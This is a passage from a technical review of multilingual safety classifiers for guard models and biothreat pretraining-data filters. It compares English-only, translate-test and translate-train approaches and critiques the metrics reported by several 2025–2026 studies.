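Hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's answer is factually wrong, are a similar reason for caution about English labels. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested them in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the detectors were small networks trained on the models' activations.

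Balani and Panda cite this study because the detectors' performance fell much less than the models' own accuracy in low-resource languages. But those detectors were trained on labels in the target language. Datta and colleagues also trained detectors on English alone, and those did far worse. The table shows average AUROC on questions about capital cities for a detector that uses the models' attention activations. The last row is approximate because it applies the reported average percentage losses to the detector's English AUROC of about 0.80.

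| Training labels | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Detectors trained on labels in each language could separate harmful from harmless text, so the activations clearly contained the information in every language. But a detector trained on English labels learned to rely on the wrong features, and moving its threshold would not help where its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. One detector trained on all five languages did almost as well as separate ones, so a developer could pool labels with little loss in performance.

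German's drop to 0.62 is surprising for a high-resource language. The detectors used activations from the moment the model began its answer, which was in the language of the question. Those activations may have depended more on the language than activations from a request do. On multiple-choice questions about science and the humanities, the average loss from training on English was smaller, at 9% to 21% of the English AUROC.

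Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion, from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and also rewrote them in locally natural wording. The team then computed a harmfulness direction for each language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

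retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the average harmful vector minus the average safe vector in English, and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. A share of 100% means that, on average, harmful requests are as far from safe ones along the English direction as they are in English. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7B Mistral model, the share was below 10% in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. It was negative in several cases, meaning the average harmful request scored lower than the average safe one.

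This result contradicts Aziz and colleagues, who found AUROC far above chance in Amharic and Swahili on two of the same models. The most likely reason is the choice of harmless examples. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same Alpaca instructions in every language, while Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from different datasets. The safe prompts in Twi, for example, came from a collection of English sentences with Twi translations. The difference between harmful and safe vectors in Twi therefore reflects both harm and everything else that differs between a question and an ordinary sentence.

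The same flaw weakens Oppong and colleagues' finding that translated and locally reworded requests gave nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. Both directions start from the same safe prompts, so if those prompts are unusual, the two will look alike however the requests are worded. They report no AUROC in the target languages, which would have shown more directly whether an English probe can separate harmful requests from safe ones.

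### Ordinary microbiology as the hard negative

For a biothreat filter, the hard negatives are ordinary microbiology papers. A paper on how a harmless virus enters cells shares most of its vocabulary, methods and style with one on making a dangerous virus more transmissible. The keyword gate that O'Brien and colleagues used makes classification harder still by removing most of the easy negatives first.

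Most web pages are easy to classify as harmless, and this can hide the problem. Suppose that 2% of the harmless documents in a language are about biology or medicine, and that a filter wrongly flags 40% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is just 1.3%. A test on random web pages would mostly miss the problem because it would include few biology or medicine documents.

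A filter may not need to make fine distinctions if its developer cares mainly about recall. The developer can set the threshold low enough to remove nearly all virology in Amharic, dangerous or not. This only requires separating virology from topics like cooking and football, and the easy-negative results suggest that English-trained classifiers can often do this once the threshold is right. Adelani and colleagues' topic results suggest the same for languages that the encoder covers.

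Like any very low threshold, this one does the most damage in languages with little scientific text to lose. The developer also has to know that the filter no longer separates dangerous papers from ordinary virology, so that the threshold can be set below the scores of both. A threshold carried over from English could instead fall in the middle of both groups' scores and keep half of the dangerous papers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns more generally that decision systems with thresholds checked only in English become much less reliable in lower-resource languages without any visible sign.

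The probe results probably overstate the difficulty in one respect, because XSTest's pairs often differ by a single word, while a whole paper offers many more clues. They understate it in another, because most people can immediately tell a question about killing a person from one about killing a Python process, but telling a risky virology protocol from a routine one can take an expert.

The choice of local examples therefore matters at least as much as their number in the threshold repair that Aziz and colleagues propose. If a developer calibrates with two dangerous papers and two news articles, the best threshold could lie anywhere between the scores of the two groups, and ordinary microbiology may fall on either side of it. Examples of ordinary microbiology in the target language would show where it falls. They are also much easier to obtain than dangerous papers, since medical schools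 and health ministries publish such text in many languages and labelling it as harmless takes less specialised knowledge.

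## Translating each document into English before classifying it

A developer can translate each incoming document into English and run the English classifier on the translation, instead of fitting the classifier to a new language. Researchers call this translate-test, because the translation happens at test time, when the classifier is already in use. In translate-train, the developer translates the labelled English examples into the target languages and trains a multilingual classifier on the result.

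With translate-test, the classifier receives only English text, so its encoder doesn't have to cover languages such as Amharic or Telugu. The developer can pick the strongest English encoder, including one with extra pretraining on medical papers. A keyword gate like the one O'Brien and colleagues built would also work on documents in other languages, because a correct translation of a German paper would contain "anthrax" in place of *Milzbrand*. A search found no evaluation of translate-test on hazardous documents, and the closest evidence comes from toxicity detection.

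### Toxicity detection in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared classifying posts and comments directly with translating them first. The five translators were the translation model NLLB, the chatbots Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and GPT-4o, and a copy of Llama trained further on translation. The toxicity classifiers were ready-made and built on encoders such as BERT and XLM-R.

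The table gives the AUROC of each method's best combination in 12 of the 17 languages. A classifier trained on the same dataset as the test posts is the ideal case. Most languages have no such classifier, so the team was mainly interested in how translation compares with a classifier trained on other data. The document counts come from FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of web pages.

| | Web documents (millions) | Not translated, trained on other data | Translated into English | Not translated, trained on the same dataset |
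|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
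| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Translation beat the classifier trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, but in four of those (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) both scores were below 0.5. In these four languages, and in Hindi and Hebrew, even the best pipeline ranked toxic posts below harmless ones more often than not. Chance is an unlikely cause, since five of the six languages come from one dataset with thousands of posts per language, but the labels may have been swapped. The results for these six languages are not evidence for or against translation.

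In the other ten languages, translation raised AUROC by about 0.1 on average and beat classifying the original text in nine. This probably overstates the benefit. In seven of the ten, the best classifier for the original text used a compressed version of multilingual BERT, which is a weak encoder. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese it used XLM-R, and translation changed AUROC by −0.03, +0.03 and +0.10 respectively. The team also picked the best combination after seeing the test results, and there were more combinations to pick from with translation. GPT-4o was the best translator for nine of the ten languages.

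Translation did about as well as classifiers trained on the same dataset, which is a much harder comparison. It scored higher in three of the seven languages that had such a classifier, tied in two, and scored clearly lower only in Russian. The Amharic score of 0.99 is hard to trust because it comes from 1,501 posts translated by a general 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

To see what the gain from translating depends on, Bell and colleagues then used the same English classifier for all translations and the same multilingual classifier for all original posts. The gain was larger in languages with more web text and in languages with better translations, and NLLB's results depended more on both factors than the chatbots' results did. The trend with web text is doubtful because the six languages with scores below 0.5 are also the six with the least web text in that comparison. The trend with translation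 quality includes only one of those six, Hindi, but it is based on just seven languages.

### Original English and translated English

Researchers long treated translate-test as a weak method. When Conneau and colleagues introduced XLM-R, they found that translate-test did worse than zero-shot transfer on XNLI. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this gap to weak translators and a mismatch between training and test text. The classifier learns from English that people wrote but then has to classify machine translations, which differ in style even when they are accurate.

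Using NLLB instead of the translations supplied with XNLI raised translate-test accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9%, but changed translate-train accuracy by only 0.2 points. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two results, but its tables support the figures given here.) This is probably because a classifier can learn despite some bad translations in its training data, while each test document gets only one translation.

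The team tried two ways to reduce the mismatch. The first was to train NLLB further, so that its English resembled the classifier's training data and it translated all the sentences of an example together. This raised XNLI accuracy from 79.9% to 83.8%. The second was to translate each English training example into another language and back (round-trip translation), then train the classifier on both the copies and the originals. This reached 85.2%, and combining the two methods reached 85.9%.

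The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the six tests, and the average over all six. RoBERTa is the English-only counterpart of XLM-R, and DeBERTa is a stronger English encoder.

| | XNLI | Star ratings of product reviews | Cause and effect | School exams | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, zero-shot | 80.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 36.0 | 69.6 |
| XLM-R, translate-train | 84.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 35.2 | 70.9 |
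| RoBERTa, translate-test | 79.9 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 36.3 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa, translate-test with both fixes | 85.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 |
| DeBERTa, translate-test with both fixes | 86.7 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

Translate-test scored much higher on tests that need knowledge or reasoning, because it could use a better encoder. It scored lower on star ratings, where a better encoder hardly helped and translation removed some of the signal. Hazard filtering probably involves both kinds of judgement. Recognising that a document is about virology depends mostly on vocabulary, as a star rating does, but telling a dangerous protocol from a routine one takes knowledge. If so, translate-test should help most with the hard negatives, provided the translation keeps the details that distinguish them from hazardous documents.

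Artetxe and colleagues also worked out how to measure the damage from translation using English data alone. Let acc(T, E) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on T and tested on E, where "orig" is original English and "round" is the same text after a round trip. Then

information lost = [acc(orig, orig) − acc(round, round)] / 2

style mismatch = [acc(round, round) − acc(orig, round)] / 2

A round trip uses the translator twice, so half the drop in performance estimates the loss from one translation. A hazard filter's developer could apply the same method to recall. Suppose recall on English test papers is 97%, but falls to 93% when both the training and test papers have made a round trip through Swahili, and to 87% when only the test papers have. One translation then lowers recall by 2 points through lost information and 3 points through the mismatch between training and test papers. Training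 on round-trip copies could recover only the 3 points. The test needs no labelled Swahili papers, but it would miss problems with text that Swahili speakers wrote themselves, such as local names for chemicals.

### Translate-train or translate-test

Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, found that both methods were far better than zero-shot transfer for languages with little text. They used XLM-R as the classifier and NLLB as the translator. The table covers three indigenous languages of the Americas and seven languages of Indonesia.

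| | Does one sentence follow from another? (Americas, accuracy) | Sentiment (Indonesia, F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 71.2 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 |
| Translate-train, with the English originals | 63.6 | 80.8 |
| Translate-test, with round-trip training data | 64.0 | 82.1 |

Round-trip training data closed the whole gap between translate-test and translate-train in the American languages. NLLB does not support most of the world's languages, including seven of the ten American ones in the dataset. Ebing and Glavaš translated those seven as if they were the most similar supported language, which still gave substantial gains over zero-shot transfer.

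Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023), in *T3L*, tested longer texts, including news articles and European Union laws. Their version of translate-test connects the translator and the classifier so that they can train together. A normal translator picks one token at each position. Theirs passes on the probability p(v) of every token v in the vocabulary, and the classifier receives the weighted average of the token vectors e(v):

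ē = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Because the translator doesn't pick single tokens, training can use the classifier's errors to adjust the translator's weights. With 100 labelled Swahili examples, this version reached 62.1% on XNLI, compared with 57.7% when the translator did pick single tokens.

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues compared their method with translate-train. Without any Japanese labels, translate-train scored 76.4% on Japanese news topics and their method scored 62.1%. On Portuguese laws, their method did better, scoring 83.2 on a measure of precision against 71.8 for translate-train. They concluded that neither approach is more accurate in general, but noted that translate-train takes more work because it needs translated training data and new training for every language and task.

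Their experiments also show how much the translator matters. The original translator was so poor at Swahili that it left most of one test sentence untranslated. The team trained it on 7,633 pairs of translated sentences, which raised its BLEU score (overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100) from 3.5 to 26.4. Classification accuracy rose from 41.2% to 59.7%. In Spanish, however, accuracy stopped improving at a BLEU score of about 22. Translations of moderate quality may therefore be good enough for some judgements, and small sets of translated sentences are far easier to obtain than hazardous documents.

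### What translation can do to a hazardous document

Technical terms are the most obvious loss in translation. Among the tasks Artetxe and colleagues compared, translation did the most damage on multiple-choice science questions, partly because specialist terms are hard to translate and partly because short answers lack context. Training translation systems to suit readers' preferences could make this worse. In *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025* (2025), the researchers chose a more "creative" system as their main entry because people prefer natural-sounding text, accepting that it might be less accurate.

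The effects of mistranslation on hazard filtering described here are inferred. A translator that replaces the name of a virus strain with "the germ" removes evidence that the classifier needs, and possibly one of the two terms that a keyword gate requires. A longer paper may not help, because the translator may get an unfamiliar term wrong every time it appears.

Translators may also drop text from long documents. Artetxe and colleagues found that NLLB, given several sentences at once without further training, often translated the first and ignored the rest. A paper with a harmless opening could then pass the filter because the classifier never received the hazardous part. Google's newer *TranslateGemma*, a family of open translation models, works best with about 2,000 tokens at a time, according to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models. An 8,000-token paper would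 have to be split into at least four pieces, and the translator might render the same term differently in each. Comparing the lengths of the original and the translation would be an easy way to catch missing text.

In tests by Bell and colleagues, Llama refused to translate some toxic posts, most often in Thai. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of posts that the original Llama had apparently refused and found that the retrained version had translated all of them. The training also raised AUROC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text available.

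Language models can be inconsistent about which sentences they refuse to translate. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of ordinary benchmark sentences, and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The affected sentences covered subjects including drugs and explosives. One about an apartment exploding passed the content filter in Polish but triggered it in Czech.

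Nobody seems to have measured how often translators refuse technical hazardous documents, but even a very low overall refusal rate could hide a serious problem. Suppose that one document in a thousand is hazardous, and that a translator refuses 30% of hazardous documents and 0.01% of harmless ones. It then refuses only 0.04% of all documents. If the classifier receives an English apology in place of each refused document, it will score the apology as harmless, and the filter will lose 30% of its recall. Flagging every refused document would catch that 30% and, in this example, remove only one harmless document in 10,000.

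Toned-down translations are harder to detect than refusals because they look normal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training a guard model on translations of harmful English prompts, using another language model to reject translations that toned down the request. In a test on Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They also found a Swahili refusal that an English keyword search had missed. A model translating into English would probably refuse in English, which is easier to detect. It is unknown whether it would tone down a laboratory protocol as readily as a harmful request. A dedicated translation model such as NLLB, which has no chatbot safety training, may avoid both problems.

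### What translating a corpus would cost

Sabolčec and colleagues translated about 5 million web documents into English to extend English quality classifiers to a hundred languages. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The translation took about 750 GPU-hours on H100 AI chips, or about half a second of GPU time per document.

The documents were a random 0.1% of those in FineWeb2's hundred largest languages, so the full set is about 5 billion documents. Translating all of them would take about 750,000 GPU-hours, or a month on a thousand H100s, assuming that compute grows in proportion to the number of documents and that documents take the same compute in every language. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, translation costs $1,500 for the sample and $1.5 million for the full set.

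| | Documents | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 280,000 | 42 |
| Telugu | 2.8 million | 420 |
| Hindi | 21 million | 3,100 |
| Thai | 36 million | 5,400 |
| German | 428 million | 64,000 |
| Russian | 605 million | 91,000 |
| All hundred languages | 5 billion | 750,000 |

The estimates are probably too low for languages like Telugu, whose text splits into more tokens. The error is probably limited, though, because the translator always writes in English, and writing usually takes longer than reading.

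The 750,000 GPU-hours would be about 23 times what Sabolčec and colleagues used to train all their models, but would add 2.5% to a 30-million-hour training run. Others have already translated text at this scale. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) describes a public dataset of FineWeb2 text in more than 500 languages, with English translations by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A developer who trains on FineWeb2 could run an English hazard classifier on those translations without translating the text again. *Trillion-Token Multi-Parallel Pre-Training Data Translated Across 36 Languages* (2026) describes about 4.8 trillion tokens of text translated from English.

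Google's TranslateGemma comes in versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. If compute time scales with size, the smallest would need about an eighth of the hours of Qwen3-32B. But translate-test is sensitive to translation quality, so a smaller translator could cause the classifier to miss more documents. Translating also slows classification. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues found that it took about 8 times longer on XNLI and 12 times longer on news articles.

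Translate-train avoids most of this computation. Translating the 198,184 labelled documents used to train the biothreat classifier into a hundred languages would take about 3,000 GPU-hours at the same rate, or 0.4% of the compute needed to translate the corpus. The real figure would be higher because the output languages need more tokens than English. The translations would probably also be worse, since Sabolčec and colleagues found in early trials that their translators did better into English than out of it.

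Almost all of the compute for translate-test goes to the languages that benefit least from it. The roughly 14 million documents in Amharic, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu would take about 2,100 GPU-hours in total, around 2% of the GPU-hours for Russian alone. For languages that the encoder covers well, a developer could run a multilingual classifier on everything and translate only the highest-scoring 5%, which would cut the 750,000 GPU-hours to 37,500. Like a keyword gate, this first step limits recall, so it makes sense only where the multilingual classifier already separates hazardous from harmless text.

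For the languages with the fewest documents, a random sample is too small to be useful. A 0.1% sample contains only 280 Amharic documents, and if one in a thousand is hazardous, it will probably contain none. Translating all the Amharic text would take 42 GPU-hours and turn up about 280 hazardous documents. Even a translator that needed ten times as much compute would take only 420 GPU-hours, so a developer can use the best one available for these languages, where translation quality is the main worry.

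## Guard models trained on translated English labels

Many developers of guard models use translate-train because safety labels are scarce in languages other than English. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes the guard model closest in design to a multilingual hazard classifier. The model is XLM-R with a safe/unsafe head, trained on 13 languages and covering 100.

Other guard models cover fewer languages or use much larger networks. PolyGuard covers 17 languages. According to Bansal and Mishra, its 1.9 million training examples combine real multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations of an English safety dataset. Qwen3Guard covers up to 119 languages and dialects, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a report from the software company ServiceNow on its own guard model. Despite this wide coverage, Qwen3Guard had low recall on Arabic and romanised Hindi hate speech.

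### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

CREST's labels come from Aegis 2.0, an English collection of about 30,000 texts from conversations with language models, labelled by human annotators. Bansal and Mishra used only the prompts. To decide which languages to translate them into, they grouped XLM-R's 100 languages by how similarly XLM-R represents them:

1. They translated MultiJail, a set of mostly harmful prompts, into all 100 languages.
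2. They ran every translation through XLM-R and averaged the token vectors to get one vector per prompt.
3. They averaged the prompt vectors in each language to get one vector per language.
4. They ran k-means on the language vectors. This algorithm assigns each language to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its languages, and repeats.

With k set to 8, the groups reflect both language family and geography. Hindi and Tamil are in one group although they belong to unrelated families, Turkish is grouped with Arabic and Persian, and Esperanto is grouped with Indonesian and Javanese. The team then picked one or two high-resource languages per group and machine-translated the labelled prompts into them. The 13 languages are English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.

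The evidence for this selection method is thin. Bansal and Mishra say they chose eight groups because inertia, the total squared distance from each language to the centre of its group, was highest there. But the lowest achievable inertia falls as groups are added, so it is highest with a single group. They also did not compare CREST with a version trained only on English, or with one trained on 13 languages picked some other way.

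### Scores in languages without training data

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on 11 languages they class as low-resource, meaning that little training data or few benchmarks exist. The larger model's average F1 over six test sets ranged from 82.6 to 86.3 across these languages, against 86.3 in English. All 11 were in XLM-R's pretraining data, so the results don't extend to languages like Yoruba or Tigrinya, where XLM-R classified topics poorly.

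These averages hardly measure false alarms, because four of the six test sets contain only unsafe prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on each of those four and 66.7 on JailbreakBench, which is half harmful and half harmless. Even if only a third of the prompts in the last set, the Aegis test split, were unsafe, this classifier would average 86.1 over all six, almost the same as CREST in English.

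The four unsafe-only sets do make it possible to work out recall. With no harmless texts, precision is always 100%, so for recall R

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1)

The table applies this to the larger CREST model and averages recall over the four sets.

| | Average F1, six sets | Recall, four unsafe-only sets (calculated) | F1, JailbreakBench | F1, Aegis test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
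| English | 86.3 | 80% | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 83% | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 82% | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 80% | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 81% | 73.4 | 82.6 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 80% | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 82% | 68.6 | 79.8 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 78% | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 78% | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 79% | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 77% | 73.7 | 80.5 |
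| Icelandic | 82.6 | 76% | 74.4 | 78.0 |

Recall barely changes between languages, but all 11 languages score below English on both sets that include harmless prompts. In Thai and Hausa, recall is about the same as in English, while F1 on the Aegis prompts is 5 to 7 points lower. Most of that loss probably comes from extra false alarms, which are less harmful in a hazard filter than missed hazards. Recall also drops in Icelandic, which Bansal and Mishra attribute to XLM-R's tokenizer splitting the language's complex word forms into many pieces.

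CREST also has trouble in English with safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. On XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe questions with similar wording, the larger model's F1 was 69.8, while flagging every question as unsafe would give 61.5.

### Training within and across language groups

To test whether the groups matter, the team trained separate models on Hindi, on Chinese and on both. They tested each model on six languages from the Indian group and six from the East and South-East Asian group.

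| Tested on | Trained on | Average F1, six sets | F1, JailbreakBench | F1, Aegis test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian group | Chinese | 82.7 | 71.9 | 79.5 |
| Indian group | Hindi | 86.3 | 72.4 | 81.3 |
| Indian group | Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| East and South-East Asian group | Chinese | 85.8 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| East and South-East Asian group | Hindi | 85.1 | 74.6 | 82.1 |
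| East and South-East Asian group | Hindi and Chinese | 87.4 | 71.8 | 82.2 |

Training on a language from the same group helped by 3.6 points in the Indian group and 0.8 points in the other. Bansal and Mishra also conclude that combining Hindi and Chinese improves both groups. But that gain comes entirely from the four sets that contain only unsafe prompts. F1 fell on both sets that include harmless prompts, so the combined model may simply flag more prompts, harmful or not.

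Within the Indian group, the model trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 over 15 languages, compared with 84.8 for the model trained on Kannada and 78.0 for the one trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, direct supervision, which means training in the target language itself, scored 84.7 and transfer from Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, transfer from Hindi scored slightly higher than direct supervision, 86.1 to 85.6.

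This suggests that developers who already translate labels into Hindi gain almost nothing by adding Assamese. It does not show that Assamese labels are unnecessary, because both the "direct" training data and the test data were English text machine-translated into Assamese, not text written by Assamese speakers.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give results for smaller languages in *IndicGuard*. They fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on English and ten major languages of India, using Google Translate to produce most of the training data. They then tested it on six related languages left out of training. Its average F1 in the 11 training languages was 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for answers.

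| | F1, prompts | Points below the training languages | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.839 | 4.1 | 0.843 |
| Assamese | 0.829 | 5.1 | 0.841 |
| Maithili | 0.806 | 7.4 | 0.828 |
| Sanskrit | 0.791 | 8.9 | 0.816 |
| Dogri | 0.769 | 11.1 | 0.805 |
| Konkani | 0.753 | 12.7 | 0.781 |

Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as about 4% to 8%, but their own figures show a loss of 5% to 14% on prompts. Konkani did worst even though the training languages included Marathi, a close relative that shares its script, so training on a related language doesn't guarantee good performance. The model may have had little Konkani text in pretraining, or the Konkani translations may be worse, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

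The team also reports that the model flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, but the reported percentages suggest an error. They match a count that treats 449 of the 450 prompts as unsafe and one as safe. The reported accuracy is 58.57% on unsafe prompts, which is 263 of 449, and 58.67% overall, which is 264 of 450. XSTest actually has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so if the model flagged 263 prompts, at least 63 of the safe ones (25%) were false alarms.

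### How many training languages, and which

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between English-only and multilingual training. The team, at NVIDIA, translated the same Aegis labels that CREST used into eight languages. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result and compared it with an earlier NVIDIA guard built on the same Llama model with English data only.

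The table gives F1 on the team's own test prompts and recall on Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful prompts that people wrote in several languages.

| | F1, English-only guard | F1, nine-language guard | Recall on Aya, English-only guard | Recall on Aya, nine-language guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 86.5 | 81% | 90% |
| Spanish | 69.2 | 84.9 | 63% | 97% |
| German | 65.8 | 85.3 | – | – |
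| Chinese | 65.6 | 85.8 | – | – |
| French | 64.4 | 85.5 | 57% | 93% |
| Hindi | 59.0 | 84.1 | 55% | 95% |
| Thai | 58.4 | 84.1 | – | – |
| Arabic | 56.5 | 84.8 | 28% | 94% |
| Japanese | 50.0 | 85.4 | – | – |

The English-only guard lost a lot of recall even in French and Spanish, which have abundant training text. Training on translated labels closed nearly all of the gap in F1. The new guard was also trained on extra synthetic data, which probably explains its higher recall in English, but its English F1 barely changed. Joshi and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't rule out that the English-only guard could already separate harmful from harmless French prompts and only needed a lower threshold.

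Training on a few languages was enough for most of the gain. The team trained further versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested each on 17.

| Training languages | F1, CultureGuard test prompts | F1, PolyGuard test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English, Hindi | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| plus Arabic, Japanese | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| plus Spanish, Chinese | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| plus German, French, Thai | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| plus Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.3 | 79.0 |

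The 17 test languages include the training languages, so these scores don't measure transfer alone. But adding Arabic and Japanese to the training data almost certainly also improved scores in languages still missing from it, because otherwise those two would each have had to gain about 44 points to raise the first average by 5.2. Going from four training languages to 12 then added only about a point.

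English may not even be the best choice for a developer who can afford just one training language. Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, tested this with two older multilingual models, mBERT and mT5. They measured how well a source language S transfers to a target language T as

Z(S → T) = score in T after training on S / score in T after training on T

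On XNLI, the sentence-pair test, mBERT trained on English reached on average 91.3% of the accuracy it reached when trained in the target language. Training on German instead raised this by 2.0 points, and training on Russian raised it by 1.6. For mT5, the figure was 95.6% with English training, and German raised it by 2.2 points and Russian by 2.5. The German and Russian training sets were machine translations of the English one.

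The gain might have come from a side effect of machine translation, such as noise that keeps a model from overfitting. To check, Turc and colleagues trained on human translations of XNLI's smaller test set and on machine translations of the same sentences. The same languages were better sources than English in both cases. However, Urdu and Thai were far worse sources than English for mBERT, and English was the better source for question answering with mT5.

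These gains are small and don't appear everywhere. On SIB-200, Adelani and colleagues found that French, Arabic and Chinese did no better than English as source languages for XLM-R. Translating labels into several languages looks like the safer choice. Turc and colleagues add that the labels must remain correct after translation, which matters more for safety data than for XNLI.

### Label errors introduced by translation

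Training a classifier on translations pairs the translated text with the original English label, so the label becomes wrong if the translator tones down an unsafe prompt. To catch this in the CultureGuard pipeline, Joshi and colleagues translate each example back into English, have the English-only guard label the result, and keep the example only if that label matches the original's. They care less about small changes in meaning than about changes in the label. A second filter uses a language model to rate the translations for qualities such as accuracy and fluency, and drops the lowest-rated ones.

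Adding both filters raised average F1 over eight tests from 83.1 to 84.2. The whole gain came from four tests that consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, where average F1 rose by 2.1 points. The average didn't change on the other four, which mix harmful and harmless texts.

As Joshi and colleagues note, the consistency filter discards a good translation if the back-translation introduces an error. It can also keep a bad translation if the back-translation undoes the original error, as can happen with idioms.

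The effect of translation errors on a hazard classifier has not been measured, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The biothreat classifier's training set contains about 66,000 proxy documents. If a translator garbled the dangerous detail in 5% of them, about 3,300 papers would read like ordinary biology but carry the hazardous label, and the classifier would learn to flag ordinary biology in that language. Translators seldom invent a dangerous detail, so most errors would lead to this kind of over-flagging.

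If the translation back into English also loses the detail 5% of the time, the filter would discard 9.75% of the hazardous papers, and almost half of those would have been good translations. It would disproportionately discard papers whose hazard depends on one or two specific details, because their labels are the most likely to change in translation, and a classifier needs these papers to learn the difference between risky and routine work.

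### Test sets that are also translations

Almost all of the results for CREST and IndicGuard in low-resource languages come from machine-translated prompts. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits what their scores mean. If translation makes a harmful prompt harmless, a classifier that correctly passes it is marked wrong, so its score is too low. But the same translation systems often produced both the training and the test data, which therefore share a style that native speakers' text lacks, and this makes the score too high.

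Translated tests also leave out things that native speakers write but an English author would not, such as local slang, mixed languages and non-standard spelling. They therefore probably overstate recall on native text most in languages where people write informally in another script or borrow heavily from a neighbouring language.

There is little evidence on the size of the problem. CREST's larger model scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of prompts with safety labels that reflect South Asian norms, and 84.9 on the same prompts translated into English. On Aya Red-teaming, the model's F1 of 90.5 corresponds to a recall of 83%, slightly above its recall on the translated sets, so recall does not always collapse on human-written prompts. However, the Aya languages are mostly high-resource, and the set has no harmless prompts.

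The guard model did worst on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local customs, where it caught only about 40%. Bansal and Mishra treat this as a sign of the gap between translated and natural data. Language is probably not the main cause, because an English-only guard did better on the same questions (an F1 of 67.4 against 56.8). The subject matter was unfamiliar, which should be less of a problem for virology than for customs.

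A developer could measure part of the bias that translated documents introduce into hazard filtering without using any hazardous documents. Medical textbooks exist in many languages, so the developer could compare the false-positive rate on Thai textbook chapters, for example, with the rate on English chapters machine-translated into Thai. A large difference would mean that thresholds set on translated documents are wrong for documents written in Thai. The comparison would not show whether recall also differs.

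### Long technical documents

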